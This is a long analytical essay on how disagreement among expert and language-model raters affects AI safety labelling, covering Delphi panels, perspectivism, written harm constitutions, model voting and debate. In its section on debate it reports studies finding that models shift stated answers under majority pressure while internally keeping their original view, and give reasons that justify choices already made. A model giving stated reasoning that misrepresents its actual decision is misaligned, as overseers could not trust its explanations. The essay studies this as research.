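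The outlooks differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the model's limits. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2. A considered an answer's boundaries appropriate if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

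### Does averaging erase a principled position?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of such scores reflects no expert's actual judgement and erases "grounded professional philosophies". The boundaries scores partly support this conclusion. If the psychiatrists give an answer 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 3.3, which none of them chose. The median, which a Delphi panel would use, is 4, so the label doesn't reflect C's objection. C also has almost no effect on which answers rank highest, because C gives nearly every answer a 2, which lowers all the means by about the same amount.

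Some of their statistical arguments are weaker. They note that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so the 96% mostly reflects C's usual score. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries and say that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A difference in strictness can make alpha negative without any such pattern. If one rater scores four answers 5, 4, 5 and 4 and another scores them 3, 2, 3 and 2, they rank the answers identically, but alpha is −0.40 (treating the points as evenly spaced). The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which means the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together a little, apart from differences in strictness.

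The scales also leave C's position on harm unclear. Jafari and colleagues say all eight scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but they later interpret C's high harm scores (means of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) to mean that C saw more harm than the others did. On that reading, C saw serious and likely harm in almost every answer. If 5 was the best score, C thought the answers were safe but inadequate, and the safety-first psychiatrist was more worried about harm than C was. The interviews could fit either reading, so they are not strong evidence about what caused the scores. Oesterling and colleagues also point out that people often explain their decisions inaccurately afterwards.

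Jafari and colleagues go too far when they write that larger pools of raters can't resolve the disagreement, because a large enough panel could produce reproducible averages. The formula that links the two columns of the table, ICC for n raters = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the figure for one rater, also predicts the reliability of a larger panel. Nine comparable psychiatrists would reach about 0.67 for severity of harm, which counts as good on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use. For boundaries, nine would reach 0.46, and about 32 would be needed to reach 0.75. The averages could still be a compromise between incompatible standards, so the objection to averaging concerns the validity of the labels more than their reliability.

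The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook on the ratings from that of the person. C may be a strict rater who also cares about culture. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study doesn't show how consistent each one's scores were. All three trained in the United States, and the study covers one field of medicine. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels.

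The psychiatrists also didn't re-rate the 360 answers after seeing one another's scores, so the study can't show what a Delphi panel would have done. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists, and B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that the psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed on principle, and that ratings made after a longer discussion might reflect conformity instead of professional judgement.

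The worry about conformity is reasonable, because raters readily follow a median. But C explained the strict standard for boundaries in a sentence, and a round with written reasons could have revealed it before anyone used the scores. The organisers could then have replaced the factor by asking separately whether the answer reminds users that they are talking to an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both questions for almost every answer. They would still disagree about which behaviour should be compulsory, but that would leave one policy decision to make instead of 360 disputed scores to resolve.

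The psychiatrists' outlooks also include predictions. B thinks that cold answers drive people away, and C's demand for a reminder depends partly on users paying attention to it. Researchers could study both, so these are questions of fact rather than value, even though three psychiatrists can't settle them by talking.

### Dalkey's tests for value judgements

Delphi's originators faced the same problem with value judgements. By 1969, organisations were using Delphi to list their objectives and divide 100 points among them, although RAND had tested the method only on factual questions. Dalkey wrote that most people saw no clear sense in which a value judgement could be accurate. He found this paradoxical, because a group of executives who had listed their company's objectives would be unlikely to accept that any other list was just as good, and so seemed to presume that theirs was in some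 sense correct.

Dalkey argued that if a group is trying to estimate a "correct" answer, the case for using the median applies to values as well as facts. He proposed three tests of that assumption.

1. Individual judgements should not be arbitrary. Asking people again is a poor check, because they remember what they said. Dalkey suggested looking at the distribution of the group's answers instead, which should not be flat or U-shaped.
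2. The group should converge when its members see feedback, since people who are estimating the same thing should treat one another's answers as information.
3. Two very similar groups should reach similar judgements and move in the same direction between rounds.

He expected some judgements to fail his tests, but thought that if most did, there would be "very little substance to the judgments". He had also noted that people hardly converge on statements of personal feeling. By his second test, such statements are not estimates of anything shared.

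In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) had two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, list and rate what they considered important to higher education and to the quality of life. Most distributions of ratings had a single peak, the two groups' ratings correlated highly, and answers converged about as much as they do on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value judgements as well as facts.

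That result doesn't necessarily contradict Dalkey's remark about personal feelings, because people asked about the quality of life may consider other people's lives as well as their own. The groups also came from the same university, so they may have agreed because they had similar backgrounds and already shared values.

Convergence is the weakest of the three tests, because conformity also produces it. The transport-planning class converged towards a mean for the importance of costs that its organisers had falsified. Suppose that panels converge on 90% of questions with a correct answer and, because members conform, on 80% of questions without one. If an organiser thinks the two kinds of question are equally common, seeing a panel converge should raise their estimate of the chance that a correct answer exists from 50% to only 53% (0.9/1.7). A failure to converge is stronger evidence, because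 it should lower the estimate from 50% to 33% (0.1/0.3).

Dalkey's other tests are more useful if organisers examine the shape of the first-round distribution and compare separate panels that each see only their own results. The first round matters because feedback can draw two camps together and hide the split. Separate panels help to rule out one kind of conformity. If members merely drift towards their own panel's median, the median doesn't move, so that drift can't explain two panels' medians shifting in the same direction.

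Even a judgement that passes all three of Dalkey's tests might reflect only an outlook the experts share, as may have happened when a panel of ophthalmologists rated cataract surgery. People building a safety dataset still have to decide whose standard to use, because the tests can only detect whether the experts share one.

### Keeping every rater's label

If no single label is correct, a dataset can include the whole distribution of raters' labels, an approach often called perspectivism. Its supporters treat disagreement as information about the item, not as noise. DICES allows this approach because it includes each rater's labels and some facts about the rater, such as age group and ethnicity.

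In *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) used the DICES dataset to question "gold" labels, the expert labels that developers treat as correct. The experts and the majority of crowd raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts said the conversation was unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd majority did. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot said it might not be the best one to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe because of bias, but 70 of 104 crowd raters called it safe.

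The gold labels in DICES were less independent than the phrase "expert consensus" might suggest. One trust-and-safety specialist labelled each conversation, and a pool of five others verified the label. Because the verifiers started from an existing label, it could have anchored their judgments.

The disagreement also varied with the reason for calling a conversation unsafe. The crowd's and experts' labels correlated at 0.70 for political affiliation and 0.66 for harmful content, but at only 0.39 for breaches of company policy. The 0.39 correlation is weak evidence that both groups' policy labels are equally good, and if the labels are meant to record compliance, the experts are better placed to give them because they write and apply such policies. The groups also differed on sexist content, where Wang and colleagues argue that a varied crowd has experience the experts lack. They propose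 taking labels from different sources for different questions, and they reject forced consensus as a goal.

Keeping the full distribution of ratings lets developers postpone some decisions about what counts as unsafe. Suppose 30% of raters call a reply unsafe. A company that sets the limit at 20% in a product for children and 50% in one for adults would block the reply in the first and allow it in the second. With a majority label, both products would treat the reply as safe. The company still has to choose the limits itself.

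The distribution also depends on how raters interpreted the question. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by 637 people of AI-generated images from a set of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The raters said how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, and they consistently gave higher ratings for others. The second rating is a prediction that researchers can check by asking those other people, so it suits Delphi much better than the rater's own judgement does. But a correct prediction would show only how harmful people find an image, which may differ from how harmful it is.

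Raters' comments on the images help explain some labels. A picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint struck some raters as violent because the paint looked like blood, but others pointed out that the description said it was paint. They disagreed about what a viewer would see and whether the viewer would have the description, which a count of "violent" labels would not show. However, only about 17% of the ratings came with comments, and a third of the raters wrote none.

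A dataset that keeps every label also keeps the mistaken ones. In DICES, labels from raters who judged the whole conversation instead of just the reply are mixed with labels from raters who had a considered objection. To remove the mistakes, someone has to decide which minority views are errors, and a developer could use the same step to discard inconvenient opinions.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest protecting minorities by adding the rules of under-represented groups to those fitted to the majority's labels. The combined model would then flag anything that any group considers harmful. Adding rules can only make the policy stricter, because rules in these models can count towards "unsafe" but never towards "safe". This would not help a group that thinks the majority is too quick to call something harmful, for example when people discuss their own illness or religion.

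Keeping each rater's label can also reveal unusual behaviour in models. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with human raters on four sets of online comments. The models were less certain when people disagreed more, as a developer would want. But when models chose a label that no human rater had given, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones. All four were small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. A dataset with one label per comment could show that a model was wrong, but not that no rater had agreed with it.

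### Writing a more exact rule

Dataset makers can avoid part of the dispute by having the label record whether an answer complies with a written rule instead of whether it does harm. Berlin and Swanda (2026) take this approach at the technology company Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They write a "constitution" for each category of harm, with required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long.

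Berlin and Swanda use a distinction from Paul Röttger and colleagues. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so their disagreements are part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, all raters apply one specified view, so a disagreement suggests a gap in the rule, and the remedy is another ruling rather than a vote on the item.

Some rules remove a disagreement by splitting the question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses. Raters who must give the conversation one label may disagree about whether it counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda ask separately whether anyone attempted to cause harm and whether harmful material appeared. In this case, the user attempted harm, but no harmful material appeared. A company investigating abusive users can use the first label, and one that only wants to keep harmful text off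 the screen can use the second.

Human raters still disagreed after reading the full, detailed constitutions. They labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Three raters failed to agree unanimously on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech and 4.3% for harassment, but on 30.1% for non-violent crime, a broad category that includes copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking. Berlin and Swanda think the documents are too long for people to hold in mind, so raters fall back on intuition. Raters also tended to choose only one category when several applied. These are failures to follow the rule, which better training or a simpler task might reduce.

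The choice of definition matters at least as much as how well raters follow it. When three raters split over a yes-or-no label, two of the three pairs disagree, so a rate of 301 splits per 1,000 means that the average pair disagreed on about 201 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda also had one language model apply different definitions of non-violent crime to the same conversations, including several definitions published by AI companies. The labels differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on which definitions were compared. Raters could therefore follow each definition perfectly and still produce different datasets.

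Someone has to decide what counts as harm. When Berlin and Swanda wrote the harassment constitution, they merged a public description, a labelling workbook and the instructions in their software. These conflicted on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated each conflict and recorded a ruling. This moves a value judgement from many raters to a few authors, but it puts the judgement in writing, where others can object to it.

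Drawing on more sources can widen the range of views behind a rule. For DiagSafe, Li and colleagues collected 204 safety provisions from the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere to avoid inheriting one company's blind spots. A language model merged the provisions into draft labels, each with a definition, value principles, and forbidden and permitted behaviour, and the team's experts revised them. But when governments disagree about what people may say, a merged label can't follow all of them, so either the model or a reviewer must choose between them.

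Exact rules also leave some disagreements open. When three leading language models applied Cisco's constitutions to real conversations with ChatGPT, they disagreed in 191 cases, many of which involved slurs in educational material or role-play about real people. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model had relied on a different passage of the same document. A human could decide these cases only by assuming some level of suspicion toward the user. The constitutions described that level with words such as "high" and "moderate", which the models interpreted differently. The right level depends on what share of such users mean harm and on whether it is worse to help a malicious user or to turn away an innocent one. A developer could estimate the share from data, but has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes.

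### Mapping the disagreement

A Delphi exercise can record disagreement instead of aiming for one answer. Murray Turoff devised the policy Delphi for questions that divide informed people. The organiser collects the main positions and the arguments for them, and panellists rate them anonymously over several rounds. *Delphi variants*, a guide from the German university PH Schwäbisch Gmünd, says the purpose is to map dissent, usually for policymakers who want to know the range of views. Helmer had seen a similar use in panels that split into two camps.

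Turoff had panellists rate an option's desirability separately from its feasibility. Safety labels would benefit from the same separation of value judgements from factual ones. A panel on mental health could rate how likely users are to leave a chat after an explicit reminder that they are talking to an AI, and separately rate how much that would matter compared with the risk that users mistake the chatbot for a therapist. If two panellists agreed on how likely users were to leave but disagreed on how much it mattered, the organiser would know that more evidence about users was unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

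Jafari and colleagues recommend that, in ordinary labelling, experts state their clinical outlook before they start and the dataset record which outlook each rating came from. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing weights is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user could be in danger or just curious. Asking for the outlook first also guards against explanations invented afterwards, but it may encourage experts to rate as they think a safety-first or culturally minded psychiatrist should.

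A policy Delphi maps the experts' positions, but someone must choose among them before a filter can enforce anything. It is also too slow to run on thousands of answers, so it suits the small number of questions that decide many labels at once, such as whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. ASSEBench has a simpler method for disputed records, which is to give each one a strict and a lenient label. Two labels are easier to use than a map of arguments, but they are based on the assumption that the experts differ only in strictness. A, B and C were looking for different things, so B could reject an answer that satisfied A because it was cold, and C could reject it because it lacked a disclaimer.

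## Can language models serve on the panel?

Expert labels are slow to produce. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two education researchers each spent about 300 hours labelling 4,857 remarks by maths tutors and refining the instructions. Some safety datasets are ten times that size, so their makers increasingly use several language models as raters.

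Language models serve on panels in two ways. In an independent vote, each model labels an item without access to the others' answers, and a fixed rule combines the labels. In multi-agent debate, which is closer to Delphi, the models receive one another's answers, usually with reasons, and answer again over several rounds.

### Keeping what four of five models agree on

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a vote among five language models to label about 51,000 prompts and responses in 13 language settings. The models came from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). Each model read an item with the relevant rule, drawn from 17 AI laws, drafts and guidelines, and answered "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". The benchmark keeps an item only if at least four models agreed on "safe" or "unsafe".

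Keeping only the items on which at least four of five models agree removes most independent errors but concentrates shared ones. Suppose each model is right on 80% of items and their errors are independent. At least four will agree on about 74% of the items, and 99% of those labels will be right. Now suppose that all five give the same wrong label to 10% of the items. The rule keeps all of these and discards about a quarter of the rest, so the shared errors rise from 10% of the original items to 13% of the benchmark.

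As with the ReasoningShield test set, discarding disputed items leaves the hardest cases untested. Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote responses close to the line between safe and unsafe, but the vote removes those that divided the models most.

To check the labels, Zhao and colleagues recruited native speakers online and had ten of them judge each sampled item against its rule. Individual annotators matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on responses. A majority of the ten matched the label on 82.7% of responses. If disagreements had been spread randomly across responses, that figure would have been about 89%, so they seem to cluster on particular responses.

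The annotators were not legal experts and may have missed subtle violations. Still, the doubt about the labels affects how to read the benchmark's results. The best filter Zhao and colleagues tested, their own, caught only 49% of the responses labelled unsafe, but some of those it missed may be responses that most people would also call safe. The check also covered only items that had passed the vote, so it can't show what the voting rule removed.

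### How often models make the same mistake

A vote works best when the voters' errors are independent, and several studies have found that models' errors are not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which reduces the effective number of independent raters from nine to about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction". Models that all lean towards "unsafe" would cause the same problem in a safety dataset.

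Using models from different developers helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and at 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent raters. Even unlimited model families would be worth fewer than three independent raters if their errors correlated at 0.34. The panel tested was still more accurate than any of its members.

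A majority vote of language models is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. Without reference labels, a project couldn't tell which model was best either.

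Choosing better models may make a panel less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

Human experts share errors too, and there is little evidence on whether they share fewer than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting 568 events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The true gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and surprising outcomes raise the correlation by making all forecasters wrong at once. None of these five studies used safety labels.

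### Does debate beat a vote?

Letting models see one another's answers could correct some of these errors or spread them. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect no gain on average. It represents each model's opinion as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and updates those counts by adding the answers the model sees from others.

This kind of debate works much like an urn that holds three balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same kind. The share of right-answer balls has a 3/4 chance of rising to 4/5 and a 1/4 chance of falling to 3/5, so on average it stays at 3/4. Debate likewise makes opinions firmer and more alike but no more accurate, whereas a vote on the first answers gains accuracy because individual errors cancel out.

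*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote if at least one response points strongly to the right answer. The apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about how models respond to a right answer. Hu and colleagues' model treats right answers as more persuasive than wrong ones, while the urn model does not. Their assumption resembles a panel where a retina specialist who points to a missed lesion can persuade colleagues who look again.

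In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested debate among three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In the control, the copies reconsidered their answers without seeing one another's. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the first majority vote, and the third model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the control did. In longer debates, the three copies eventually amounted to roughly one independent opinion.

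Written reasons did not reliably explain why a model had changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In one model, 65% of the changes that followed debate were already present in these early answers, compared with 22% in the control. The explanation an organiser reads may therefore be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

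Other experiments found something like conformity pressure. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but many failed to correct themselves when the majority was wrong. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a majority and found that it still represented the premise of their original answer. Some models counted as persuaded may therefore have changed only their stated answer. Hiding one small model's own earlier answer raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%.

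Extra rounds may not help. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that accuracy fell as models debated for more rounds before voting, though adding models raised it slightly. Most of these experiments used small models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument.

### What SCALE's percentages measure

*SCALE* (2025) reports much larger benefits from discussion. In its system, two copies of GPT-4o, each with the persona of a social scientist, label social media posts, discuss disagreements for up to three rounds and revise their instructions. Discussion improved agreement by an average of 41.1% and accuracy by an average of 15.4% over seven tasks with expert labels.

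These look like relative gains, not percentage points. The paper also reports that discussion resolved 21.7% of the initial disagreements, so agreement can't have risen by more than 21.7 points. The two figures would fit a rise in agreement from about 35% to 49% of posts. GPT-4o's published accuracy with its basic prompt averages 64% before discussion and 72% after, a gain of about 8 points. Across all four prompt styles, the gain is about 10 points, or 16% of the starting figure.

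The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 58% to 77% for identifying a cancer story's narrator but stayed at 91% for detecting emotions in tweets. The study had no control group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time.

An agreed label can reveal little about how the models reached it. In one published exchange, two models disagreed about whether a tweet asking for help with a recalled phone was neutral or negative. In the first round each adopted the other's label, so they still disagreed. In the second, the model that had switched to "neutral" went back to "negative". They finally settled on "neutral", which matched the expert label.

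He and colleagues ran a harder test, using 336 remarks by tutors on which their two experts had initially disagreed. For each remark, they gave each expert's label to a copy of GPT-4o and had the two copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual consensus in 52.1% of cases, or 47.6% when each copy also had a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would match the consensus about 50% of the time.

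The personas did not create independent panellists either. Labels from one model under different personas agreed more (kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90) than labels from different models with the same persona (0.48 to 0.64).

### Debate compared with human safety labels

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on safety labels. The dataset contains 11,100 chatbot responses to attempts to get harmful answers, and people scored each response from 1 to 10. In the debate, one copy of a small model, Qwen3-14B, argues that the response is unsafe, another defends it and a third decides.

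Debate clearly helped the small model. Agreement with the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then fell slightly to 0.72 after five. GPT-4o, a larger model, did at least as well judging alone, with a kappa of 0.76.

The human labels may favour GPT-4o slightly. Lin and colleagues sent a response for a second human review when the scores from the first person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points. The reviewers did not see the models' scores. But if the first person and both models made the same mistake on a response, it did not get a second review.

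### A synthetic panel without a right answer

In *PSI-Delphi*, a technical report from December 2025, Khan and Prithula ran a Delphi entirely with models. Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 scored, on a scale from 5 to 10, how much protection six things deserve when governments regulate generative AI in education. After the first round, each model saw the anonymous scores, the mean and the written reasons. In the second round, all three gave identical scores for four of the six items. People scored highest, at 10, followed by the integrity of knowledge, at 9.5.

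The first-round agreement is probably overstated because of a clerical error. When the model called Rater 2 explained its changes, it gave earlier scores that differ from the recorded ones on five items:

| Item | Recorded first score | First score according to Rater 2 | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of knowledge | 9 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Society | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Data | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Educational processes | 6 | 5 | 7 |
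| Institutions | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |

Rater 2's first-round reasons appear beside the wrong items too. For instance, the reason listed under "data" is about schools. Matching each reason to its correct item gives exactly the scores that Rater 2 later stated. With those scores, the first-round ICC falls from the reported 0.92 to about 0.75.

The models apparently received means calculated from the misplaced scores, which were wrong by between a third and two thirds of a point, but they still converged. This was an accidental and much milder version of the false-feedback experiments on people.

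Three models completed the Delphi exercise and produced nearly the same ranking. Khan and Prithula acknowledge that this doesn't show the ranking is right. It also doesn't show that teachers, pupils or lawyers would agree with the ranking. The models may have converged because they learned from similar texts. Khan and Prithula recommend synthetic panels for early exploration, with human experts checking the results, but they also present the ranking as a challenge to current regulation, and agreement among three models gives that challenge little support.

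### Sending experts to disputed items

Disagreement between models may be more useful than their agreement. He and colleagues had six models from different companies label 6,595 new remarks using an early version of the experts' instructions, which defined 29 teaching moves. They scored the disagreement on each remark as

D = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> n

where p<sub>c</sub> is the share of models choosing label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three and 1 if all six differ.

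Each expert then labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained the choices, which took just under three hours. The experts did not see the models' labels, which could have anchored them. A language model used the experts' answers to rewrite the instructions. When the six models applied the new version to 4,032 other remarks, they matched the experts' consensus 64.9% of the time, up from 53.4% with the early version. With the instructions that the experts had revised by hand over six months, the models matched it 57.8% of the time.

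How the experts contributed also mattered. When they reviewed revisions that a model had drafted, accuracy hardly changed (52.0% or 53.7%, depending on what happened to the parts they did not review). This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as DiagSafe, whose experts approved nearly every rubric that a model had written.

The experts had already finished the six-month project before the three hours of work, so newcomers might not do as well. The same two people also supplied the labels used for scoring, and matching their labels does not prove that a label is valid. Choosing items for expert review by judge disagreement would also have missed the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong if the judges had all chosen the same wrong label.

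## How should rounds be run so that the labels can be trusted?

Guides to running a Delphi panel come mostly from medicine, conservation and the social sciences, and are written for panels with a few dozen questions. A safety dataset can have thousands of items, so its organisers have to decide which items justify a second round. *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment* (Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into six steps: setting up the panel and its questions, choosing software, writing items and scales, giving feedback between rounds, handling dropouts, and analysing the results. It discusses the pros and cons of several options at each step without prescribing one.

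The table lists the steps of a procedure for safety labels that fits the evidence on drift and accuracy. It also gives the main drawback of each step and what supports the step.

| Step | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Collect private first ratings and keep them for good | Raters start without item-specific facts | Experiments on anchoring and false feedback |
| Return disputed items, plus a small sample of agreed ones | Most errors that all raters share go unnoticed | Judgement, with some support from almanac experiments |
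| Show anonymous reasons before any count or median | Time to write, edit and read them | Mixed experiments on reasons; judgement on the order |
| Let raters flag an unclear rule | Affected items start again | Judgement |
| Stop when ratings are stable | Some items stay disputed | Judgement, informed by experiments on conformity |
| Publish first and final ratings | Work to protect raters' identities | Judgement |
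| Run three checks on the labels | Extra ratings | Designs borrowed from experiments |

### First ratings

Organisers should store every rater's first rating, which feedback hasn't influenced, and never overwrite it. They should store with it the version of the policy that the rater used.

The IDEA protocol, which grew out of Australian work on biosecurity, also begins with private answers. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains that the name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts look into a question and answer it alone, compare answers, discuss the differences, and make a second private estimate. The organisers then average the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

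In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first estimates averaged 10.16 because one was extremely high, while all the others were 0.50 or lower. Only three experts changed their estimates after the discussion, but the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. The median of the first estimates was 0.50 or lower, so a project that used medians would have gained much less from the discussion.

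In a broader test, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and that the Delphi step removed some ambiguity and further improved individual judgements.

The protocol is limited for safety labelling because it covers only questions of fact, not value judgements, and because it is slow. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so 200 disputed items would take each expert at least ten days.

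The guides disagree about how much experts should know before they first answer. Hemming and colleagues hold back background data until after the first estimates, because experts can anchor even on irrelevant numbers in it. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend summarising the evidence at the start, especially for panels with mixed backgrounds, so that everyone starts with the same understanding. Safety raters need the policy from the start, or they will be answering different questions. Facts about a particular item, and any model-suggested label, can wait until the second round. Holding back these facts means that raters will at first disagree about some that a reference sheet could have settled, and more items will need a second look.

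Keeping first ratings also limits the damage when raters leave. Khodyakov and colleagues write that it is not rare for half of a panel or more to drop out. Suppose seven of ten raters call an answer harmful. If two of the other three leave and nobody changes their mind, agreement rises from 70% to 88%. The IDEA protocol excludes anyone who leaves after the first round from the final result. Khodyakov and colleagues also mention the option of carrying forward the person's last answer. That is safer for labels, because a dissenter's rating still counts after they leave.

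### Which items go back

Organisers should decide what counts as a disputed item before they see any ratings, because picking the definition afterwards would let them choose how much disagreement to report. Khodyakov and colleagues tested five types of consensus measure, and the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. For a yes-or-no label, a disputed item could be any item on which the raters aren't unanimous.

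If raters' errors are independent, re-rating the items they agree on is mostly a waste of money. Three such raters who each mislabel 7% of items will split on about 20% of the items, but all three will be wrong on only about one in 3,000. Dalkey also found that a second round tended to worsen answers that were already accurate. Real raters share errors, but asking the same three people again is a poor way to find these errors, because none of them has a reason to object to the label.

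Khodyakov and colleagues point out that dropping items once the panel agrees on them abandons the repetition that defines the Delphi method, and that people who answer only once can't learn from other views. Two panels that wrote reporting standards for such studies treated agreed items differently. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) removed them from the survey, while *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) required at least 80% support in two rounds. Four of the 41 items in ACCORD's first round passed that threshold and then fell below it in the second. Support for one of them, about reporting the role of patients and the public, dropped from 87.5% to 73.1%.

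Those panellists were voting on what a checklist should contain, which is closer to a preference than to a judgement about a particular answer. Still, a labelling project shouldn't assume that first-round agreement will hold. A reasonable compromise is to return a random sample of the agreed items along with the disputed ones. If many labels in that sample change, the organisers can return the rest of the agreed items. Mixing the two also keeps raters from assuming that every returned item was disputed.

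### What raters see before they answer again

Raters should first see their own earlier rating and the best reasons for each competing label, without names or numbers. A rater who sees one argument for "harmful" and one for "harmless" can't tell whether she is in the majority, so she has to judge the arguments. This matters most on small panels. If one of three raters learns that the other two disagree with her, she knows the whole vote.

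Sharing reasons has helped mainly when raters could check them. Showing percentiles worked no better than showing medians when Dalkey and colleagues tested them, and on a panel of three, percentiles would reveal nearly as much as the ratings themselves.

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend that feedback include the panel's average and spread, and a note on whether the panel has reached consensus. Organisers who want to show the median can do so after raters have read the reasons and recorded a second rating. The note on consensus is better left out, because the remaining dissenters would learn from it that they are delaying an agreement.

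Somebody has to edit the reasons raters give for their ratings. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest grouping comments by the rating they support and picking out the main themes, which leaves raters with less to read. The editor must also remove clues to the writer's identity or status. Editing gives the editor some influence over the result, because a badly summarised argument will persuade fewer people. The original reasons should therefore stay on file.

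If raters need to question one another, they can do it anonymously. Khodyakov describes ExpertLens, a RAND online system with a moderated message board. Because a moderator costs money, moderated discussion is better suited to a few questions that affect many labels than to hundreds of separate items.

### When the rule is unclear

Raters who find a rule ambiguous need a way to say so. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against an "I do not know" option, because panellists are chosen for their expertise and can revise a best guess later. Niederberger and colleagues, however, offered their panel a "cannot evaluate this item" option because the survey required an answer to every question.

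Raters could have a flag for "the rule is unclear", separate from "I do not know", because it reports a problem with the policy rather than a gap in the rater's knowledge. A rater who ticks the flag would still enter a provisional label and would quote the unclear phrase. The organiser then gets a best guess as well as a warning, and raters can't use the flag to skip difficult items.

The policy's owner should rule on flagged phrases before the second round. A new ruling changes the question, so raters should rate the affected items again in private. Gattrell and colleagues likewise treated any item whose meaning had changed as a new item. The amount of rework depends on how many items the phrase affects. A ruling on one unusual case may affect three labels, while a new definition of "medical advice" could require redoing a month's work. Testing the policy on a small batch first should catch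 some of these problems while they are easy to fix.

### When to stop

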